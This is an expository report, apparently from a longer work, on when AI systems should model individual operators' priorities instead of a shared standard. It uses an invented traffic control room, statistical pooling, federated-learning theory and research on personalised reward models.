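Suppose the tipping point and an operator's stable view are both 60, with the usual noise of 16 points. About 1.6 choices then give as much information as one rating, and the break-even number for the room rises from 4 to roughly 6. If the tipping point is instead 32 points from the operator's view, the operator will take the same option about 98 times in 100. Nearly eight choices then give as much information as one rating, and the break-even number is roughly 30.

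The Bradley–Terry formula leads to a similar rule. The information in a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first option. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.20 when it is 73%, 0.05 when it is 95% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The information also depends on how much the options differ, so a choice between two nearly identical plans reveals little about priorities even if p is 50%.

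Designers can collect less data by choosing which pairs of responses to show each user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, chose each new pair to target what was most uncertain about the user's weights. With this method, 15 answers achieved what took more than 40 with randomly chosen pairs.

### When full sharing or full separation is optimal

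*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that a similar break-even point exists for a much wider class of models. In federated learning, participants train models without sharing their data, exchanging only model parameters with a central server. In the theorem, m participants hold N examples in total, or n = N/m each if the shares are equal.

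The researchers compare two methods, full sharing and separate training. In full sharing, each participant improves a common model on their own data, the server averages the results, and everybody uses the average. In separate training, each participant fits a model to their own data and exchanges nothing. The researchers measure excess risk, which is how much worse a participant's model performs on new data than a model with the best possible parameters for that participant.

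Their measure of heterogeneity, R², is the average squared distance between each participant's best parameters and the average of everyone's best parameters, with more weight on participants who have more data. It corresponds to τ² summed over all the weights. Leaving out constant factors, Chen and colleagues show that:

- the excess risk of full sharing is at most 1/N + R²;
- the excess risk of separate training is at most 1/n, whatever R² is;
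- no method can guarantee an excess risk below 1/N plus the smaller of R² and 1/n.

The threshold is therefore R² = 1/n, where n is the number of examples per participant. Full sharing matches the best guarantee any method can give when R² is below this threshold, and separate training does when R² is above it. The threshold is 0.01 with 100 examples each and 0.0001 with 10,000, so as participants collect more data, smaller differences between them are enough to favour separate models.

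The proof of the third result, the limit on all methods, has two parts. First, even if all the participants were identical, N examples could determine their common parameters with only limited precision, which gives the 1/N term. Second, Chen and colleagues construct participants whose parameters differ just enough to matter but are hard to tell apart from n examples. They use logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so the result applies directly to operators choosing between two plans. With d weights, 1/n becomes d/n in the limit on how precisely anyone can estimate them, consistent with the rule of about dσ²/τ².

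The theorem ignores constant factors, which is why one of the extremes can always be optimal under it even though partial pooling beats both in the control room. With a known average, partial pooling at most halves the error of the better extreme, and it does so at the break-even point, where the error falls from 64 to 32. A factor of two could easily determine whether a personal model is useful.

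For the same reason, a designer can't use 1/n as a numerical cut-off. In the control room, R² is about 64 squared points, which is greater than 1/n for any n, so a designer using that cut-off would choose separate models from the first judgement instead of after the fourth, which is correct. The cut-off is wrong because it omits σ², which the theorem treats as one of the constants and which is 256 here.

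The guarantees also cover the worst case, and an ordinary workplace may be easier. The limit on all methods assumes that participants have roughly equal amounts of data. And the proofs require a strongly convex loss, meaning that the penalty for wrong parameters curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point, like a bowl. Fitting a few weights to varied cases can meet this condition, but training a neural network generally doesn't, because its penalty can have many low points.

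Chen and colleagues offer a practical rule that doesn't require estimating R². The designer trains both a shared model and separate ones, measures their errors on test data, and keeps whichever has the lower error. The researchers warn that neither method is necessarily good enough in practice and that more sophisticated ones may do better, but they consider these two a good starting point. In the control room, the designer has to set aside some of each operator's judgements for testing, which leaves fewer for fitting. If there is nothing to score predictions against, the designer has to estimate R², a problem the researchers left open.

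The 2021 paper also analysed an intermediate method, which fits an individual model for each participant but adds a penalty, λ, for differing from the shared one. The researchers could not show that this method matched the limit at intermediate levels of heterogeneity, though they suspected their proof was the weak point. The journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), describes the main result more cautiously as an approximate alternative whose threshold is sharp up to a constant. It adds that training a shared model and then adjusting it on each participant's own data is also optimal under some extra conditions.

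Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, showed that the intermediate method reaches the limit at every level of heterogeneity, given a suitable λ. The result still requires strong convexity and holds only up to constant factors. In the simplest case, where each model is a single average and the loss is half the squared error, the weight on a participant's own data is 1/(1 + λ). Setting λ to σ²/(nτ²) then gives exactly the insurers' credibility weight, so in this case the method is the same as partial pooling.

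Yu and colleagues also tested the trade-off on image recognition, with data that differed little between participants. On handwritten digits, a simple logistic model was correct 78.3% of the time with separate training and 83.9% with full sharing. The accuracy of their intermediate method rose from 81.2% to 83.1% as they increased the sharing. Neural networks generally benefited from sharing too, although the theory doesn't cover them. When the researchers simulated participants who differed a lot, more personalised models had smaller errors. These experiments support the general pattern, but none involved people's priorities, so they don't show where operators fall on the scale.

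*Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) examines a middle ground between one shared model and one model per person, where a few models serve many participants. It divides the error of this approach into a part that depends on how different the participants are and a part that comes from limited data.

### What each operator would have to supply

A rule of four judgements applies to one weight on one kind of incident. More complicated personal models need far more data. Westin and colleagues had 36 solved conflicts per controller, which were too few. Language models learn preferences through a reward model, which scores possible responses and serves much the same purpose as an intent model. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, training a reward model normally takes thousands of labelled examples, which few people would ever provide.

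Separate reward models trained for each user performed poorly. An alternative that describes each user by a few weights on scoring functions learned from all users reached the same performance with about one twenty-fifth of the data. With 40 answers per user, using more than six scoring functions added little.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each compared 15 pairs of responses so the system could estimate their weights, then judged 15 personalised responses against the default ones from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Most of the paper's other results rely on language models simulating users. Simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones, which would make the data requirement look too low.

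Other studies use similarly little data per person. *CoPL* (2025) tests personalisation with 8 or 16 labelled pairs per user, although its users belong to artificial groups with built-in preferences. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a shared model reads a few of the user's past choices before predicting new ones. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, but a fourth brought no further gain. All of these methods depend on a large pool of data from other people, so they don't show that a model trained from scratch on one person's data could work with so little.

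In the invented control room, collecting the data mostly takes operators' time. If a careful judgement takes five minutes, collecting twelve from each of 20 operators takes 20 hours. For one kind of incident, this reduces the squared error from about 62 with a shared model to 16 with partial pooling. Another twelve judgements from each operator would take 20 more hours and reduce the error only to about 9. If operators' priorities in one kind of incident, such as a tunnel fire, don't help predict their priorities in another, such as a stalled lorry, covering ten kinds would take 200 hours at twelve judgements per operator for each kind.

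## When a difference in priorities changes the right decision

Collecting twelve judgements from every operator would give the manager of the invented control room a much more accurate estimate of each person's priorities. The extra accuracy helps only if it changes what the system does. If all 20 operators would hold traffic when a tunnel fills with smoke, the system should give them all the same proposal to hold traffic, even if they weight safety very differently.

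The value of personalising is the expected gain from choosing the best action for each operator over choosing one action for all:

value of personalising = average value of each operator's own best action − average value of the best single action for everyone

Suppose the system can propose a cautious plan or a fast one, and the cautious plan's advantage for each operator equals that operator's weight on safety minus a cut-off. If the cut-off is 60, the cautious plan scores 8 points higher than the fast one for an operator whose weight is 68, and 8 points lower for a colleague whose weight is 52. The earlier choice between holding and releasing traffic also had a cut-off of 60, where the two options tied, but its scores used a larger unit.

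The operators' stable views have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8. With the cut-off at 60, neither plan is better on average. If the system proposes the same plan to everybody, that plan will be wrong for about half the operators, whose views lie an average of 6.4 points from the cut-off. Giving those operators the other plan would gain an average of 6.4 points in half of all decisions, or about 3.2 points per decision overall.

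In a more dangerous incident, the cut-off might be 40. The cautious plan is then better by 20 points on average, and only an operator below 40 would prefer the fast one. The chance that a room of 20 includes any such operator is about one in eight. The value of personalising falls to about 0.016 points per decision, roughly 200 times less than before, although the operators disagree just as much.

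For two plans and views that follow a bell curve, the general formula is

value = τ × (φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z)))

Here z is the distance between the cut-off and the average view, divided by τ, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the curve beyond z. The expression in brackets is the unit normal loss integral. Raiffa and Schlaifer first discussed it in the 1960s, according to *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023). The integral is 0.399 when the cut-off is at the average and 0.002 when it is two and a half standard deviations away.

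Personalising is worth more when operators disagree more. In the second room, where τ is 16 instead of 8, it is worth 6.4 points at a cut-off of 60 and 0.8 at a cut-off of 40. Doubling the spread therefore doubles the value for the close decision (60) and multiplies it by about 50 for the lopsided one (40), because views below 40 are less rare.

### How much of the value imperfect estimates capture

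These figures apply only if the designer knows every operator's stable view. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the expected benefit of learning everything about an unknown quantity from the expected benefit of collecting a particular dataset. A designer who has a few judgements from each operator can expect only the second, smaller benefit.

Partial pooling pulls each estimate towards the team's average, so the estimates are less spread out than the operators' real views. The estimates have a standard deviation of τ√Z, where Z is the weight on an operator's own data. When the cut-off is at the average, the value is proportional to this spread, so the estimates capture a fraction √Z of the value. With two judgements per operator, Z is 1/3 and the estimates capture about 58% of the 3.2 points. With twelve, Z is 3/4 and they capture about 87%.

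The fraction gets smaller as the cut-off moves further from the average. The table gives the value in points per decision for the first room, assuming the designer knows the team's average and both variances.

| Cut-off | Operators for whom the best shared plan is wrong | Views known perfectly | Two judgements each | Twelve judgements each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 52 | 16% | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
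| 40 | 0.6% | 0.016 | almost 0 | 0.004 |

With a cut-off of 52, two judgements capture only 12% of the value, because they rarely justify moving an operator's estimate from 60 to below 52. If the system used each operator's raw average instead of pooling, then after two judgements it would lose about 0.7 points per decision compared with proposing the cautious plan to everyone. It would too often treat a chance low answer as a real preference for speed.

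A control room handles different kinds of incident, so the value over a year is an average weighted by how often each kind occurs. If one incident in ten has a cut-off of 60 and the rest have a cut-off of 40, the average value is about 0.33 points, and the close incidents account for 96% of it. The manager could collect judgements on those incidents alone and use a shared model for the others.

Operators are least consistent on close decisions, as Boerstler and colleagues found with pairs of kidney patients. But a decision that is close for the team may not be close for every member. If the system in the first room always proposed the fast plan at a cut-off of 60, a mistake about an operator at 61 would lose only one point. The operators above 68 make up only a sixth of the team but would account for about 61% of the possible gain.

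### The same calculation in medicine

In *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, the health economists Basu and Meltzer (2007) defined this quantity for patients who rank the effects of treatment differently, and called it the expected value of individualised care. They measured what doctors could gain by knowing each patient's preferences, such as how much a given state of health reduces that patient's quality of life, using the example of treatment for 65-year-old men with prostate cancer in the United States.

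Finding the cost-effective treatment for each patient was worth about $70 million a year, compared with only $0.7 million for identifying the treatment that was cost-effective on average. The value of individualised care almost disappeared when insurance left patients no reason to consider the difference in cost between treatments. A patient who pays the same either way may choose a much more expensive treatment for a slight benefit, and other people bear the cost.

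Basu and Meltzer also recommend accounting for how much doctors already adapt treatment to the patient. Control-room operators can do something equivalent by overriding proposals. If they already reject every proposal that doesn't suit them and carry out their own plan, personal models wouldn't change the final decisions. They would save only the time and attention that overriding takes.

Heath and Pechlivanoglou (2022), in *Prioritizing Research in an Era of Personalized Medicine*, show how to calculate the average loss from giving every patient the same treatment. The analyst finds the treatment with the highest average benefit, works out how much each patient would lose by receiving it instead of their own best treatment, and averages the losses. This is E[max NB − NB*], where NB is a treatment's benefit to a patient after costs and NB* is that patient's benefit from the treatment that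 is best on average.

It is difficult to know how the same person would have fared under each option, because nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient. In Heath and Pechlivanoglou's hypothetical disease, treatment reduces the risk of a serious event from 40% to 20%, but 30% of treated patients have side effects. Treating everyone is best on average, even though a patient who would have escaped the event anyway gains nothing from treatment. The result changes considerably with the analyst's assumptions about the unobserved outcome.

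Some of the variation that such a model counts is luck, which no doctor could use to choose a treatment. A designer of intent models can make a similar mistake by putting the raw spread of operators' answers into the formula, because part of that spread is noise that no personal model could use. In the first room, single answers have a variance of 320, or a standard deviation of about 17.9. Using that standard deviation in place of τ gives a value of 7.1 points at a cut-off of 60, more than twice the true figure.

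The value is also an upper limit on the benefit of personal models, so an organisation can use it to decide how much they are worth before building any. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reports that the measure is most informative when it is close to zero, and that what a high value implies depends on which patient attribute produces it. An organisation can end a project early if the value is low, but if it is high, the designer still has to show that the system can learn the differences between operators and that it ought to follow them.

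### How much a better shared answer achieves

Research on web search shows how much a better shared answer can achieve without personalisation. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010), in *Potential for Personalization*, asked 125 Microsoft employees to rate at least 40 results for each query as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to them personally. Seventeen of the queries had ratings from at least six people. The researchers scored each ordering of the results from 0 to 1, where 1 was the best possible order for a given person, and gave more credit for relevant results near the top.

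For the query "slr digital camera", the search engine's list scored 0.52 for one participant and 0.23 for another. The best single list for both would have scored 0.97 and 0.96. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore came from a poor shared list, and personalising could have added only 0.03 and 0.04. The gap between the best shared list and personalised lists, which the researchers call the potential for personalisation, grew as they made one list serve more people.

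*Beyond the Commons* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz), an earlier study with 15 participants, found that the best shared ranking would improve on the search engine's by 23%, and the best individual rankings by 38%. *The Potential for Personalization in Web Search* (Dumais, 2016) gives improvements of 46% and 70%. In both cases, at least three fifths of the possible improvement needed no personal information. The remaining improvement may be an overestimate, because the best individual rankings fit each person's recorded ratings perfectly, including any that they would have changed on another day.

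The system that Teevan and colleagues built achieved little of this potential. It inferred a person's interests from the files on their computer and the websites they had visited. Rankings based on files alone scored 0.47 and those based on browsing alone scored 0.53, both below the search engine's 0.57. Combining the personal scores with the search engine's shared ranking raised the score to 0.59.

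The researchers then gave the system to 170 employees for five weeks and displayed three results above the normal list. Participants clicked on 5.5% of these displays when the results were personalised and 4.3% when they were ordinary. This comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the system showed ordinary results mostly when it had too little relevant information about the person to personalise them. Those searches may have differed in other ways too.

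Dumais recommends learning when to personalise search results. Almost everyone who searches for "facebook" wants the same page, but people who search for "SIGIR" may want a conference on information retrieval or the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction. In one simple rule she describes, the system predicts that a person wants the same result again if it was the only one they chose the last two times they entered the query. The rule covered about 12% of queries and was right about 95% of the time. A system could similarly predict an operator's intent from their own record when they always handle a type of incident the same way but colleagues handle it differently, and use the shared model otherwise.

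### Decisions that operators cannot make separately

A search engine can give two people different lists because one person's list doesn't affect the other person. Some control-room decisions can also be made separately for each operator. If two operators supervise unconnected roads, the system can hold traffic on one road and release it on the other.

A joint decision needs one answer for everyone it affects. Aircraft land on a runway in one order and with one set of gaps, even if one controller wants wide gaps and another wants narrow ones. Two operators who supervise the same tunnel can't have it both open and closed. In these cases, personalising has no value however much the operators disagree, because the system can't carry out a different action for each of them.

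Knowing individual priorities may still help the system choose the joint action, especially when the people sharing a decision change from shift to shift. Suppose the plan depends on how the average priority weight of the operators on duty compares with a cut-off of 60. Adapting the plan to a randomly chosen pair gains about 2.2 points per operator, compared with 3.2 for someone deciding alone. The gain falls to about 1.3 for five operators and to zero for all 20, because their average is the shared model.

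Averaging also gives operators a reason to exaggerate. If an operator with a weight of 68 shares a tunnel with a colleague whose weight is 50, their average is 59 and the system proposes the fast plan. The first operator could get the cautious plan by claiming a weight of 80, which would raise the average to 65. In a separable decision, the same operator gains nothing by overstating a preference.

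Many decisions can be made separately for each person but still affect others. Suppose each hold in the invented room diverts traffic onto neighbouring roads and leaves the operators there worse off by 8 points in total. With a cut-off of 60, a system that follows each operator's own view holds traffic in half of all cases. Compared with always releasing, the operators making the decisions gain 3.2 points on average and their neighbours lose 4, so the room as a whole is worse off by 0.8. If the system counts the neighbours' loss, it holds only for operators above 68, and the room gains about 0.7. Insurance caused the same problem for prostate cancer patients, who made choices without counting the costs that others paid.

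### Whose values the calculation should use

The calculation has mostly used the operator's own weights to judge each action. By those weights, an operator's best action is at least as good as any action chosen for the group, so a perfectly accurate individual model can only help. But the organisation that employs the operators and the drivers waiting in the tunnel may have different priorities.

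Suppose the organisation's official weight on safety is 65. In an incident with a cut-off of 60, the organisation prefers the cautious plan and, by its values, loses 5 points each time an operator uses the fast one. Personal models would propose the fast plan to half the operators. Compared with proposing the cautious plan to everyone, this would gain 3.2 points per decision by the operators' values but lose 2.5 by the organisation's.

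An individual model can also reproduce an operator's mistakes. One person may habitually underestimate how fast a queue grows, treat one company's lorries more leniently than another's, or skip a waiting period that the rules require. A model trained on these choices will treat all three habits as priorities unless the designer gives it other evidence. It may still be highly accurate on the choices set aside for testing, because the operator makes the same mistakes in those.

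Copying the operator also removes an independent check. Suppose an operator misjudges 10 incidents in 100, and a system built separately from that person's habits disagrees with 8 of those misjudgements, so 2 pass without a warning. If a personal model instead reproduces 9 of the 10 errors, those 9 pass without a warning, and the operator may feel more confident about them because the system agreed. A system that disagrees more often also raises more false alarms, so an independent system is useful only if its objections are often right.

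Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge that an AI system with a different approach can catch errors that people miss, but they also cite evidence against an overall benefit to team performance. They argue that many people will still want AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, particularly when it acts on their behalf in high-stakes decisions. Such an AI would not simply copy past behaviour, because a tired operator may make choices they would not make when rested.

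In one survey, 150 people in the United States compared types of AI that were all equally accurate. In 5 of 16 fields, including medical allocation and military targeting, a significant majority preferred a system that could explain itself and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A good shared standard could fit that description as well as a model of the individual user could. In more detailed questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter of participants considered it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information. Over half considered it essential or very desirable that the system correct systematic errors or biases. The participants were members of the public judging imagined systems, and because those systems were all equally accurate, they never had to choose between familiar reasoning and a better decision.

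### Professional discretion and a common standard

One reason to follow operators' differences is that organisations hire trained people partly for their judgement. Written policy can't anticipate every incident, and two experienced operators may both be reasonable even if one accepts more delay than the other. An operator must also supervise the plan once it is under way, which may be easier if it resembles the one they would have made. Operators are also more likely to reject unfamiliar advice, as the MUFASA experiment showed.

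Discretion means judging the case at hand, while a personal model repeats a pattern from earlier cases. Operators can exercise discretion just as well by overriding a shared proposal. They also don't always prefer advice that resembles their past practice. In later trials, controllers sometimes preferred optimised solutions to ones modelled on their own.

A common standard protects the people affected by the decisions. A driver's wait should depend on the incident and the traffic, and it is hard to justify a longer wait just because a different operator was on duty. Common practice also makes handovers easier, because an operator starting a shift can predict what the system has been doing. And if the organisation has chosen a weight of 65 after considering the risks, it has reason to object when its own software uses 52.

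A common standard may be wrong, though, and a shared model then makes the same error for all 20 operators. The standard may also be no more than the average of their habits. If everyone follows it, the organisation loses the chance to notice that one operator's unusual practice leads to fewer accidents. This is a good reason to let operators depart from the standard and to study the results, but a weaker reason to build their departures into software before anyone knows whether they work.

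Neither argument settles the matter for every kind of difference. Keswani and colleagues describe military medics who were willing to delegate triage decisions to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, provided it was within an acceptable professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured patients from their own group. Medics can accept a range of priorities and still rule out some grounds for a decision.

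An organisation could apply the same distinction by letting a personal model follow a difference only if:

- repeated judgements show that it is stable, and the designer has ruled out differences in information, skill and caseload;
- the resulting action complies with the rules and would be acceptable from any operator;
- the operator still endorses the difference after seeing it described, with time to think;
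- the organisation could explain it to the people who bear the consequences.

An operator who prefers to hold traffic a little longer after a minor collision would probably pass. An operator who releases it before the required safety check would fail on the rules, however consistently they do so. One who treats a particular haulage company more leniently should fail on the last condition, and perhaps the third. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who claims to value educational diversity but mostly chooses graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing the user the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision. An operator's answer can't settle the question alone, because someone may sincerely endorse a practice that the rules forbid.

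A permitted range is one way to apply the second condition. For example, the organisation could keep its official weight of 65 but let personal models use any weight from 50 to 70, moving estimates outside the range to its nearer end. When the cut-off lies inside the range, each operator gets the same plan as they would without the range. If the cut-off is 60, an operator at 75 is still above it after the system lowers their weight to 70. When the cut-off lies outside the range, all operators get the same plan, and by their own values they lose at most about 0.4 points per decision on average. By the organisation's values, a permitted departure loses at most 15 points in a single decision. Without the range, an operator below 40 could get the fast plan in an incident with a cut-off of 40, which would lose 25 points.

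## Groups of operators, and shared models with individual settings

A designer who finds real differences between operators can group similar operators and build one model per group, or build one model for everyone with a few numbers adjusted for each person. Both designs need less data than a separate model for each operator. Most published tests of them use people's judgements of text written by language models, and the results are mixed.

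### Groups set in advance

The simplest groups are the ones an organisation already has, such as roles, sites and shifts. The designer can form them without analysing anybody's choices, and a new operator has a group on the first day. But a group model can correct only for differences between groups. The between-operator variance has two parts:

τ² = variance between the groups' averages + average variance within the groups

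Suppose the invented control room has ten day operators, whose stable views average 56, and ten night operators, whose stable views average 64. Each average is 4 points from the overall mean of 60, so the variance between the groups is 4² = 16. The other 48 of the room's variance of 64 lies within the groups. Even a designer who knew both averages exactly would reduce the squared error only from 64 to 48.

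The designer can combine this gain with individual data by pulling each operator's estimate towards the average of their shift instead of the whole team's. This lowers the error of partial pooling from 43 to 35 with two judgements per operator, but only from 16 to 15 with twelve, so grouping helps most for operators who have supplied little data.

Some operators will be in the wrong group. For example, an operator who has moved to nights may still work the way they learned to on days. If the system uses the night average for them, the expected squared error is 48 + 8² = 112, compared with 64 for the shared model. Once a quarter of the operators are in the wrong group, the group model is no better than the shared one. This one-quarter limit holds for any two groups of equal size, because the wrong average is twice as far from a group's centre as the overall mean is, and squaring makes the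 added error four times as large. If people are already in the wrong groups when the designer fits the averages, the two averages move closer together and the gain shrinks more gradually.

It is also hard to establish that the shifts differ at all. With ten operators per shift and six answers from each, the difference between the two shift averages would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points even if shift had no effect. The observed gap of 8 points is less than twice that. Dividing the operators by role, site and shift at once would leave two or three people in each group, with little more data than a separate model for each operator has.

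*LoRe*, a paper on personalising language models (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), objects that categories such as demographics or personality types may overlook variation within each group.

A group model can beat a shared one even when the groups are random. Suppose the manager puts the 20 operators into random groups of four and collects twelve judgements from each operator. The group averages have an error of about 53, compared with 62 for the shared average, because an operator's own answers make up a quarter of the group's data instead of a twentieth. Random groups do better whenever each operator has supplied more than the break-even number of judgements. To show that real groups are useful, a designer should therefore compare them with random groups of the same size.

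### Groups found in the data

A mixture model assumes that each operator belongs to one of several types, without specifying in advance who belongs to which. The software starts with a rough guess at each type's priorities and then repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

1. It calculates the probability that each operator belongs to each type, given that operator's judgements.
2. It re-estimates each type's priorities from everybody's judgements, counting each operator in proportion to those probabilities.

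In the version of the control room with two clusters, half the operators have a stable view of 52 and half have a stable view of 68. If an operator gives two judgements that average 64, the probability that they belong to the higher cluster is 62%, assuming the usual noise. If twelve judgements average 64, the probability is 95%.

The designer can then assign the operator to the more likely cluster, which gives an estimate of 68 after either two or twelve judgements. Alternatively, the designer can average the two clusters, weighted by those probabilities, which gives 62 after two judgements and 67 after twelve. With two judgements from each operator, the weighted average has an error of 42, compared with 61 for assignment to a single cluster and 43 for partial pooling.

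If the operators' views follow a bell curve, there are no clusters, but software will still divide them into as many groups as the designer requests. The table shows the squared error in this case, assuming the software sorts operators by their average answers and the designer knows each group's average stable view.

| Method | Two judgements each | Twelve judgements each |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64 | 64 |
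| Two groups | 50 | 33 |
| Three groups | 47 | 25 |
| Five groups | 44 | 20 |
| Partial pooling | 43 | 16 |

More groups bring the error closer to that of partial pooling but never below it. In practice the designer must also estimate each group's average, and the raw average of its members' answers can be very misleading. With two judgements per operator, the higher of two groups will give answers that average about 11 points above the team's mean. Its members' stable views average only about 4 points above it, because some of them are in that group only because their answers happened to be high. Using the raw averages would give an error of about 105, much worse than the shared model's.

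Adding groups always improves the fit to the judgements used for fitting, so the designer has to choose the number of groups by comparing models with different numbers of groups on held-out judgements.

### Reward models for two groups of annotators

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) fitted separate reward models to groups of annotators. They used a public dataset in which people compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. From the choices of 21 annotators, they learned an embedding for each person, a list of numbers that is similar for people who make similar choices. They split the annotators into two groups by embedding and trained a reward model for each group, using 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

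The shared model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two group models scored 53.2% and 52.7% on their own groups.

Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that grouping improves the models, but the evidence is weak. The gain is about one percentage point or less, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also doesn't report how well the shared model performed within each group, give a reason for choosing two groups, or compare those groups with random ones.

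The similarities between annotators may be partly due to chance. With embeddings of eight numbers, the paper highlights three pairs of annotators with a similarity of at least 0.75. Random embeddings of that length would produce about two pairs this similar among the 210 possible pairs of 21 annotators. With embeddings of 16 numbers, the highlighted similarities were no higher than 0.45 and involved different pairs.

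A better shared model would have helped more than grouping did. On the same dataset, shared models trained by Bose and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues were right at least about 60% of the time.

Models for fixed groups also have trouble with people who don't fit any of the groups. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) point out in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a new kind of person usually requires a new model or retraining.

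### One model with a few numbers per person

A designer can describe each person by a few adjustable settings instead of assigning people to groups. The data must then record who made each choice. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) explains that developers of reward models usually merge annotators' choices by majority vote or a similar rule, which removes this information.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the score that person u gives to response y to prompt x as

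r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

- e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers with which an existing reward model describes the prompt and the response. Training leaves this description unchanged.
- V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns, learned from everybody's choices. Each column is a direction, meaning a way of scoring responses.
- w̄ is a list of K weights that everybody shares.
- δ_u is a list of K numbers showing how far person u departs from the shared weights.

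In the invented control room, each plan's description could be its scores on safety and on avoiding delay, so V isn't needed. Holding traffic scores 9 and 1, and releasing it scores 4 and 8.5. With shared weights of 0.60 and 0.40, both plans get 5.80. An operator who puts 0.08 more weight on safety and 0.08 less on avoiding delay has δ_u = (+0.08, −0.08). This raises the score for holding by 0.64 to 6.44 and lowers the score for releasing by 0.36 to 5.44.

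The shared model needs less data from each person because δ_u is small. A separate linear model for each person would have 4,096 weights to learn from that person's choices. With K = 8, each person adds only eight numbers, and the software learns the 32,768 numbers in V from everyone together. The break-even number is proportional to the number of weights, so it falls by a factor of about 500, provided that people's differences lie within the eight directions in V. For a new person, the software can keep V and w̄ fixed and estimate only δ_u.

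Fitting minimises the usual penalty for wrong predictions plus two further terms:

λ_pop × ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over people of ‖Vδ_u‖²)

The double bars denote the size of a direction. A large λ_δ pulls each operator's model towards the shared one, as a small Z does in partial pooling. When λ_δ is zero, the individual terms are unconstrained.

An earlier version, LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, gives each person a list of weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. LoRe therefore needs at least two columns to represent people with opposite tastes. Eldagla and colleagues let weights be negative, so one person can reward what another penalises. On artificial users, their method was right 89% of the time with one column, while LoRe was right 51% of the time with one column and 89% with two.

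The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many different combinations of V and the weights give exactly the same predictions. No column of V has a fixed meaning, so a supervisor couldn't tell from δ_u alone that an operator is cautious. They would need to look at the complete direction V(w̄ + δ_u) or at the choices it predicts. If the designer fixes the goals in advance, as with safety and delay, each person's weights can be interpreted, but the model can't represent differences over anything the designer left out.

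### How varied the people must be

Learning V from choices is harder than learning one person's weights once V is known. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) works out when a system can learn both efficiently. The paper measures regret, the value a person loses when the system recommends something other than their best option.

His condition is that people must differ along every direction that can change which response is best. When it holds, a simple method that always acts on its current best estimates keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. When it fails, the worst-case regret of every method in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of decisions. For a system that learns from a fixed dataset, if the condition holds, halving the acceptable regret adds a set number of examples to those required, rather than doubling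 them.

Suppose plans in the control room affect equipment wear as well as safety and delay, and the system has to learn how each plan scores on all three. If every operator weighs delay and wear in the same ratio, their choices reveal only the combined effect of the two, so the system can't learn to score them separately and may recommend the wrong plan to an operator whose ratio is slightly different. This doesn't matter if wear never changes which plan is best.

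A population meets the condition if its members' weights cover all K directions, which takes at least K people. A model with eight directions could therefore work for 20 operators, but five operators could be enough only if some directions never affected the best choice. The operators must also differ from one another. If all 20 think alike, they provide little data for learning how to personalise, though there is also little need to.

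Kang proves that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, but only if each person's best option beats the next best by some minimum margin. An operator whose view is almost exactly at a cut-off doesn't satisfy that assumption. He tested the theory only in simulation, where regret for ten artificial users who met the condition levelled off well before the end of a 400,000-round run. That supports the claim that variety is sufficient, but a control room would never collect so many choices.

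### Learning from a few examples without retraining

A model can also adapt to a new person from some of their past choices in its input, without changing any parameters. Sun and colleagues examined whether this in-context adaptation works for people unlike those in the training data.

The paper proves that a simplified, single-layer version of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can keep making errors about some new people even with unlimited examples. As someone's preference for an option gets stronger, how often they choose it levels off near 100%. The simplified model applies one fixed linear rule to these choices, and no such rule can recover everyone's preference strength. The paper describes the failure as fundamental, but the proof doesn't cover full-sized transformers.

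Response times can supply the missing information because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard model of decision-making in which

strength of preference = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

with choices coded as +1 and −1. When the lead of one option over the other rises from 2 to 4 in the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of choosing it rises only from 88% to 98%, but the expected response time falls by more than a third.

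The researchers tested the method on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, on data from most of the participants and treated the others as a new type of person. The table shows the model's accuracy on the new type.

| Past choices shown | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

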